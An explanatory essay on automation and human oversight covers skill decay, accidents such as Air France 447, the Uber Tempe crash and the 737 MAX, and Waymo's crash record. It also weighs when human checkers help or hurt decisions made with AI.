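The organisation with the strong checker is acting sensibly, because it misses 8.8 per cent of errors averaged over working periods and outages, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. It also bears all the harm from its mistakes and foresees that skills will decay, so a bad outage can occur in the model without complacency or greed. An organisation that can pass some of the harm on to others would keep even less skill.

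The result assumes that people and the checker supply independent evidence that adds up, so that one can stand in for the other. If the checker made expert judgement more valuable, for example by raising questions that only an expert could answer, a better checker could be a reason to keep more skill. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, that errors are no more common during outages than at other times, and that people use a working checker sensibly. In real jobs, people may not discover a failure until it has done damage. The illustration also has the checker out of action about a fifth of the time, which few organisations would tolerate. If outages were much rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to keep its skills, but it would also need them less often.

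Gan and Gan acknowledge that existing studies don't isolate the mechanism they describe. The colonoscopy results fit it poorly, since the Polish doctors kept doing nearly as many examinations by themselves. The mechanism fits a company that stops paying for practice better than one whose staff get lazy. To test the mechanism, they propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and repeatedly testing team members without it.

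### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

Some regulators require recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactors, under which a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming the job. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise handling certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

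The reactor rules are the better model, because they require a test as well as a minimum amount of practice. Three takeoffs and landings are little evidence that a pilot can navigate without the computer or recognise a false airspeed reading, the skills in which Casner and colleagues found problems.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), concerned about a rise in manual handling errors, also urged airlines to include manual flying in training and normal flights. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was not well positioned to determine how often they did it.

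What people practise also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp, but most of them left the flight director on, so they practised following its instructions rather than scanning the instruments themselves. Pilots whose airline training had included handling puzzling instrument readings did no better with the failures than those whose training hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults.

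Practice on the job may harm people other than the learner. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. If the AI does help to find adenomas, doctors working without it will miss some that it would have caught. This is a reason to use simulators where good ones exist, and to test people often enough to find out how little practice they need to keep their skills.

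Organisations can also reduce the amount of skill they need by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's illustration, if the organisation with the strong checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent during an outage, it would immediately catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent. It would have to investigate many more harmless cases, but it could make the change on the day. Training takes longer. If people lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they have to start with 37 per cent more skill than the job requires to stay above the required level until then.

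### When is it harmless to lose a skill?

People have always let skills go when tools made them unnecessary, and keeping all of them would waste time. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots. They call the change "skill reallocation" and think it can do good. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps could concentrate on reaching the parts of the bowel that are hard to see.

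The attention that automation frees doesn't always go where it would do the most good. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) re-examined the Japanese study and noticed that doctors had found about twice as many invasive cancers in patients examined without AI as in those examined with it. They suspect that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese researchers reply that these cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed to begin with. This is plausible, since a cancer that size is hard to overlook, but nobody has yet shown where the doctors' attention goes.

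Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it in a hurry. Gan and Gan say an organisation needs little or no human skill in reserve if it has another checker that is good enough, can safely wait or stop, or can bring in outside experts in time. An office can replace a broken calculator, but a crew whose flight management computer fails over the Atlantic has to navigate with the skills and equipment on board. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy if the AI is down for the day, so in this respect it is more like the office.

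However, a skill may be useful for more than taking over from the machine. Almost nobody needs long division any more, but someone who has done little arithmetic may not notice that a bill is ten times too high. The pilots who lost track of their position had the same problem. They could go years without tuning beacons, but they still needed the habit of asking where the aircraft was, even while the computer was working, so that they could check it.

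## What have accidents and abandoned replacements shown?

Experiments on takeover and studies of pilots' skills each examine one weakness, but real accidents usually combine several, along with causes that have little to do with automation, such as a badly repaired part. Critics of replacement often cite accidents as proof, so this section covers what the investigators found.

### Air France 447

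On the night of 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the airflow, and ice crystals probably blocked them. The French air accident investigators reconstructed the next four and a half minutes in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

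- 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnected. One copilot took over by hand and raised the nose.
- 2:10:16. The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds, and began reading out error messages.
- 2:10:36. The speed on the left display became correct again, but the aircraft was still climbing.
- 2:10:51. The stall warning began to sound, and continued for 54 seconds. The copilot flying kept pulling the nose up.
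- 2:11:42. The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- 2:14:28. The aircraft hit the sea.

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was still easy to keep in the air. In the BEA's simulation, with no input from the copilot, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left and its pitch and altitude changed only slightly.

The most important design decision was what to tell the crew. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they displayed no message about this. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. Norman had described this problem twenty years earlier.

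The flight director and the stall warning made the situation worse. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared, at one point indicating a climb, and the BEA thinks the copilot may have followed them. The stall warning switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it depended on as invalid. The warning started again when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

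The accident also supports the argument about skills. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or to handle false airspeed readings at high altitude. Autopilots do nearly all the flying at that height, so the copilots had little chance to learn this on the job.

But much else went wrong. The European regulator had studied how these probes iced up and decided not to require airlines to replace them. Air France was replacing them anyway, and had fitted new ones to its first aircraft two days before the crash. The captain left no instructions for crossing the storm zone. The copilots did not tell each other what they were trying to do, and the one flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast.

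Defenders of full automation can also cite the accident. The procedure for false airspeed begins with switching off the automatic systems and setting a known pitch and thrust. A computer could set the pitch and thrust without being startled, but it would need to identify which readings were false. In two similar incidents that the BEA studied, an autopilot came back on while two speed readings matched but were both wrong.

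### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a person to sit behind the wheel, watch the system and intervene. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives most of the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and Smart Cities Dive adds the second step from the same investigation:

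| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up from the area where she had put her phone |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. By the time the system detected the emergency, it could not avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision, leaving that to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber said was incompatible with its own system at the time, according to Streetsblog USA.

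Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951 against giving people the job of monitoring automation. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

But the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, which is different from the fading attention of Mackworth's volunteers. Drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones, and the NTSB told the US Senate that human error played a part in the large majority of the 36,560 deaths on American roads that year. The automation probably made it easier to look away for so long, but one crash is not enough to tell how much difference it made.

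The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software would have saved her without anyone's help. But Uber tested the software on a crash it already understood, which is much easier than handling an unfamiliar one. The car was also a prototype, so the crash rates of driverless taxis in regular service are better evidence about finished systems.

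### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like older 737s when its nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). This automation did not replace anybody. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with that sensor badly calibrated. The false readings set off warnings almost at once, and after the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, who pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force but could not stop the dive. The aircraft crashed about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

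Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure immediately and override it without exceptional skill or strength. But it had left MCAS out of their manuals. Karmini and Mason (2019) report in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* that the pilots were never told how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned. Bainbridge's point about leaving people to handle the machine's failures applies here in an extreme form, since the pilots did not know MCAS existed. Her points about boredom and lost practice explain much less, because these pilots were flying by hand and paying close attention.

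Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent the second crash. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar sensor failure shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. Boeing and the FAA had already told pilots to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

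The Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they saw Boeing as the catalyst but believed the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. These included the miscalibrated sensor, poor records of earlier faults, and weaknesses in training and teamwork, according to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019). An aviation safety consultant quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) also blamed the FAA for inadequate oversight.

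Relying on one sensor was an engineering mistake that could be corrected without a theory of how people and machines work together. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and limited how far MCAS could move the tail. The FAA also required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator. Comparing the sensors makes it less likely that pilots will have to take over, and the training helps if they do.

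### Who gets the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who worked with it but had limited control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In EPIC's summary, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

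After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the operator, although managers had removed the second operator and relied on the remaining one to do the emergency braking. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

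Elish's idea fits this outcome better than it fits the operator's conduct. The operator had a steering wheel and a brake, and probably enough time to use them, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking at her phone. Treating her as the only person responsible is harder to justify, because Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and had removed other safeguards.

Blame sometimes shifts from the human operator to the companies involved. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as the magazine Airways reports. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and faulted them for acting too slowly on probe icing and pilot training. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according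 to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The legal battle was likely to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

The appeals court went well beyond the accident report when it used the word "solely," because the report includes the copilots' actions in the chain of events. But the BEA was trying to prevent another crash and expressly avoided assigning blame, so its list of causes cannot establish who deserved punishment. The verdict also leaves open how the crash happened.

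### Tesla's Model 3 line

Companies also give up on replacing people for reasons unrelated to safety. Tesla built its Model 3 production line in Fremont, California, around robots, and even planned to use them for final assembly, which carmakers mostly leave to people. Tesla expected this to cut costs, but it raised them, according to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*. Tesla had promised 5,000 cars a week, but Live Science's *Elon Musk Says 'Humans Are Underrated'* puts the rate at the end of March 2018 at about 2,000.

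That April, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). Tesla scrapped a complicated network of conveyor belts and gave some of the work back to people.

Some of the robots did the job badly. Musk told investors in May 2018 about one that was supposed to place fibreglass mats on battery packs but struggled to pick them up, which human hands do easily. Tesla had spent months automating this task before it tested whether the mats made the car quieter. It found no difference and stopped using them.

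But robots were only "one of the factors" in the delays, as Business Standard notes. Musk also told CBS that Tesla had put too much new technology into the car at once, according to GeekWire. Customers were waiting for their cars, so weak demand was not the problem. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, after adding another assembly line in a large tent. Because it made several changes at once, it is unclear how much bringing people back helped. Tesla also kept robots for work they did well, such as welding.

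The case is evidence against automating every step before checking that the machines can do it. It offers little evidence for or against Bainbridge's ironies, because the robots failed at the routine work itself.

### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant for customer service, which it said did the work of about 700 full-time agents. Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026) repeats Klarna's launch figures of 2.3 million conversations in the first month, 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries, and answers in under two minutes instead of eleven. The difference in times overstates the assistant's advantage if customers with difficult problems still went to people.

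In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reports that AI had cut costs but service quality had fallen short of the company's standards.

Many headlines presented this as a complete reversal, which exaggerates both the original replacement and the retreat. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna still had "the few thousand human agents" it paid through outside contractors, and that it hoped to replace them with people working flexible hours from home. Its own workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, but Finextra attributes this to employees leaving and not being replaced. Those figures include employees in every department but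 not the contractors' agents, so they are a poor measure of how much customer service work AI had taken over.

Klarna did not go back to using less AI either. In November 2025 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was moving towards a blended model in which AI handles routine requests and people take the complex or sensitive ones.

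Klarna's retreat therefore had at least two causes. The assistant did some of the work less well than Klarna wanted, and some customers prefer a person even when the machine's answer is correct. Better software can fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Klarna's statements are also hard to assess because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025, and stood to benefit from looking both efficient and attentive to customers.

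The blended model leaves people with the hard cases, but they usually have some time to deal with them, as the clerk in the bank example does. The copilots of flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning starting.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators mostly study flights that end badly. When the BEA investigated flight 447, it also looked at thirteen other incidents in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time. Four crews did not identify the problem, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure for it. All thirteen aircraft still stayed within safe limits.

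A sudden handover with poor information was therefore not enough to cause a crash. The BEA studied only incidents for which it could get both recordings and crew reports, and it knew of several others, so thirteen safe flights out of fourteen is not a success rate. The thirteen flights are also weaker evidence of human skill than they seem, because a pilot in this situation may need to do little more than avoid overreacting.

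A crew can also overreact and recover. In 2003 both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled the nose up after ice blocked at least two probes. The stall warning went off several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet during the four-minute episode. The pilots of flight 447 never responded to the warning by pushing the nose down for long enough to recover.

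When a machine prevents an accident, there may be no incident to report. In normal operation, an A330's computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. If a pilot pulls back too hard, the flight may still land normally and never be investigated. Crash statistics likewise leave out the collisions that emergency braking prevents in cars. To compare people with machines fairly, researchers would need to count all the malfunctions and mistakes each handled, including those that caused no harm.

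The clearest human rescue in these cases happened on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed. A different crew was flying it from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down in the same way. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, adjusted the surface by hand for the rest of the flight, and landed safely. Their written report mentioned some faulty readings but not the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor. The mechanics did not find the real fault, and the aircraft crashed after taking off the next morning.

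## When is a system safer with fewer people in control?

The crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft on the evening before it crashed are a good argument for keeping people in control. But people can also turn a brief malfunction into a crash, as the copilots of flight 447 did. Whether a system is safer with people in it depends on how often each of these happens, and a simple formula is a useful start:

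unrecovered failures = failure rate × chance that the person does not recover

Suppose a machine fails 10 times in 100,000 hours, and its operator fails to recover one time in five. Engineers then make the machine more reliable, and the operator, who now gets less practice, fails four times in five. (All these numbers are invented.)

| System | Failures per 100,000 hours | Chance of no recovery | Unrecovered failures |
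|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| New machine, ten times as reliable | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New machine, twice as reliable | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |

Bainbridge would be right about the operator of either new machine, but only the machine that is twice as reliable makes the system more dangerous. The operator has become four times as likely to fail, so the machine's failures must fall by more than a factor of four for the system to be safer. Whether the critique of replacement holds therefore depends on how much both failure rates change, which somebody has to measure in each case.

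By the same formula, removing the operator from the machine that is ten times as reliable would raise unrecovered failures from 0.8 to 1 per 100,000 hours, or one more accident every 500,000 hours. An operator who causes accidents more often than that by interfering when the machine is working properly makes the system less safe. That threshold rate falls as machines improve, because operators have fewer failures to recover from but just as many hours in which to interfere.

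The formula leaves out this interference, differences in severity, and the new kinds of failure that automation can bring, such as the one MCAS caused. It also treats failures as independent events, which is a serious mistake if hundreds of identical machines can have problems at once.

### Trains and fighter aircraft

Driverless metros have the longest record. Lille opened one in 1983, and Paris finished converting Line 1, its oldest, in 2012. The trains have no driver and often no staff on board, though people in a control room watch the line and others go out to trains that break down. Millions of passengers ride these trains every day, and serious accidents have been rare.

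Driverless trains can be very safe, but it is hard to tell how much of this safety comes from removing the driver. Driverless lines tend to be newer than others, and many have platform doors, which keep people off the track whether or not the train has a driver. Paris installed platform doors on Line 1 as part of its conversion, so comparing the years before and after does not isolate the effect of removing drivers.

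Driverless trains can also fail in ways that a driver would have prevented. In 2019 one in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the control system did not detect this, though a driver would have noticed within seconds that the train was going the wrong way.

The case for automatic action is clearer in fighter aircraft. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with a system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so the system waits until an attentive pilot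 would already have pulled up.

The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. On a training flight in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived. The instructor shouted over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Nobody has run a controlled trial, but the evidence is good because an unconscious pilot cannot recover, and an aircraft seconds from the ground would probably have crashed without the system.

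Bainbridge thought that failures too fast for people to handle require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. Her example was a nuclear reactor. She expected people to have more time in an aircraft, but emergencies in an F-16 can also be very fast.

### Waymo's crash record

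City streets are a much harder test than a closed track, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, has by far the most data on them. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
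|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. They imply that Waymo's taxis had about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo compares its taxis with passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same cities, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for crashes not reported to the police.

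These adjustments matter because the human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71 per cent lower in Phoenix. A reader who distrusts the San Francisco estimate will still find a large reduction in Phoenix.

Researchers outside Waymo have also found large reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a 68 per cent lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving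 the latest cars. So although Waymo's cars are newer than most, the better brakes and sensors in new cars explain little of the difference. Neither comparison is limited to sober, attentive drivers, who would be harder to beat.

Empty cars complicate the comparison more, because about half of driverless crashes involve a taxi with no passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of crashes involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure was 44 per cent for cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. They cannot explain why Waymo's taxis had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians when the human rate implies 93.

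The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes against an expected 169. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Jang found that in fairly serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit other vehicles. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could contribute, although Jang found no sign of it in how they were moving at impact.

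Waymo's record is still too short to show much about deaths. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate human drivers would have caused only about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results don't necessarily apply to a country road in a snowstorm.

### Waymo's remote helpers

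Waymo's taxis sometimes need human help, so they are not fully automated in the strict sense. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the company employs "fleet response" agents who respond to the software's requests for guidance in uncertain situations. The crash data therefore reflect the performance of the cars and these agents together.

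These helpers have an easier job than the safety operator in Tempe, who had to prevent a collision within seconds. A driverless car generally stops when its software can't determine how to proceed, and then signals a helper. The software therefore has to avoid the collision, and the helper only has to get the car moving again. One helper can also serve many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

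On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but their requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

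Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car sends a question to a human helper every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two helpers can handle that. If a power cut makes every car send a question every five minutes, the company needs 200 helpers. (These numbers are invented too, since Waymo's account gives no staffing figures.) Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

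The delays were dangerous even without a collision, and crash rates don't include them. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electricity company fire that started the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers to the hotline for emergency crews. Some taxis blocked other taxis. Helpers may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately, according to a comment from Stanford CIS.

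Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively and with less human help. That is probably the right remedy for power cuts, but the next emergency may be different. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block the streets after an earthquake or flood. Hiring more remote helpers would not help cars that cannot connect to them. Missy Cummings wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance, which seems sensible because emergency crews may have to work around the taxis.

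### When a person makes the answer worse

As a machine improves, a person who checks its decisions can go from reducing mistakes to adding them, because the checker will sometimes overrule a correct decision. Suppose a machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the checker corrects 30 per cent of them but also overrules 5 per cent of the right answers. The checker fixes 60 cases and spoils 40, so the total falls to 180 mistakes. If a better machine makes only 10 mistakes, the same checker fixes 3 and spoils about 50, so the total rises to about 57.

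*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to beat the better one when it was the person and fall short of it when it was the AI. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating things such as text. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so combinations may now fall short more often.

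In two medical studies, language models did better alone than when people used them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual references scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap among the public. Language models given a medical scenario directly named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases.

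Both studies used written scenarios, in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. A real patient may not mention the most important symptom, so somebody has to ask about it and examine the patient. The second study shows how much can go wrong in that exchange, but the patient has to be part of it.

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence from practice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software assigned most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, though some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial supports using fewer people, but a radiologist still read every scan, so it does not show what would happen with none.

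Hurricane forecasting allows an unusually clean comparison, because the US National Hurricane Center scores every forecast against what the storm did. Its forecasters consult many computer models, now including one from Google DeepMind, before they issue the official forecast. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September 2026 the model's forecasts of storms' tracks were also better than the official ones, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The forecasters could see these better track forecasts but, on average, departed from them.

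DeepMind's model had also done well the year before, which matters because one good season in a contest among a dozen models could be luck. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that in the Atlantic in 2025 the model was slightly better than the official track forecast up to three days ahead, while the official forecast beat nearly everything else. The model was still ahead in mid-October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that it predicted the time of that landfall to within a few hours three days in advance. The traditional physics-based models were at least a day late.

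Forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady. A model can shift its track sharply every six hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need a forecast that doesn't. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had smaller errors overall than the official forecast, but it jumped around much more. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). This steadiness is an advantage of human forecasters, but a program could also smooth out the jumps, and it would be easy to test whether it did so as well as a forecaster.

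The case for forecasters is better on storm strength. DeepMind's model only matched the official strength forecasts in 2026, and in 2025 forecasters were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP that the specialist "becomes more important than ever" because a model's track forecast does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). That is a good reason to keep a specialist to judge the storm, but a weak reason to let the specialist adjust the track.

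### The cliff-edge principle

If partial automation is the problem, one response is to skip it. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, propose leaving a task to people until a machine can do all of it, and then handing it over completely. They call this the cliff-edge principle, because human involvement drops all at once instead of gradually. They exempt small sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or require faster reactions than people have, such as a car's stability control.

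The principle follows from the formula if partial automation is as bad as Norman thought. But some partly automated systems work well, so Young and Stanton go too far when they write that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems". On London's Victoria line, trains have run automatically between stations since 1968, while an operator in the cab works the doors and starts the train.

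Young and Stanton also demand "perfect reliability" before the jump to full automation, which no machine will ever have. By the formula, a machine only has to do better than the people it replaces, even after counting the harm from failures that people would have recovered from. Young and Stanton acknowledge the harm of waiting, citing an estimate that cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. In the meantime, they propose using the same sensors to inform drivers.

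The principle also doesn't cover how a developer finds out that a machine is ready, so at best a company can use it to decide what not to sell. Someone has to test the machine on real roads first, and during those tests a person has to sit behind the wheel, as in Tempe.

Young and Stanton expected it to take several decades before a machine could drive with no human fallback. Waymo has already gone much of the way by limiting the task: its taxis serve only certain cities, on roads it has mapped, and can stop when they are stuck. Young and Stanton could fairly reply that they meant the whole driving task in all situations, and that Waymo still uses human helpers. But few human drivers can handle all situations either, and a company that waits for a machine that can may never launch a service.

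### One pilot awake

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that some can rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two and letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

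In simulator flights, one pilot in each crew left the cockpit for up to two and a half hours. In one experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during this period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together. A second pilot in the cockpit takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and no device can yet detect all the signs that a person would.

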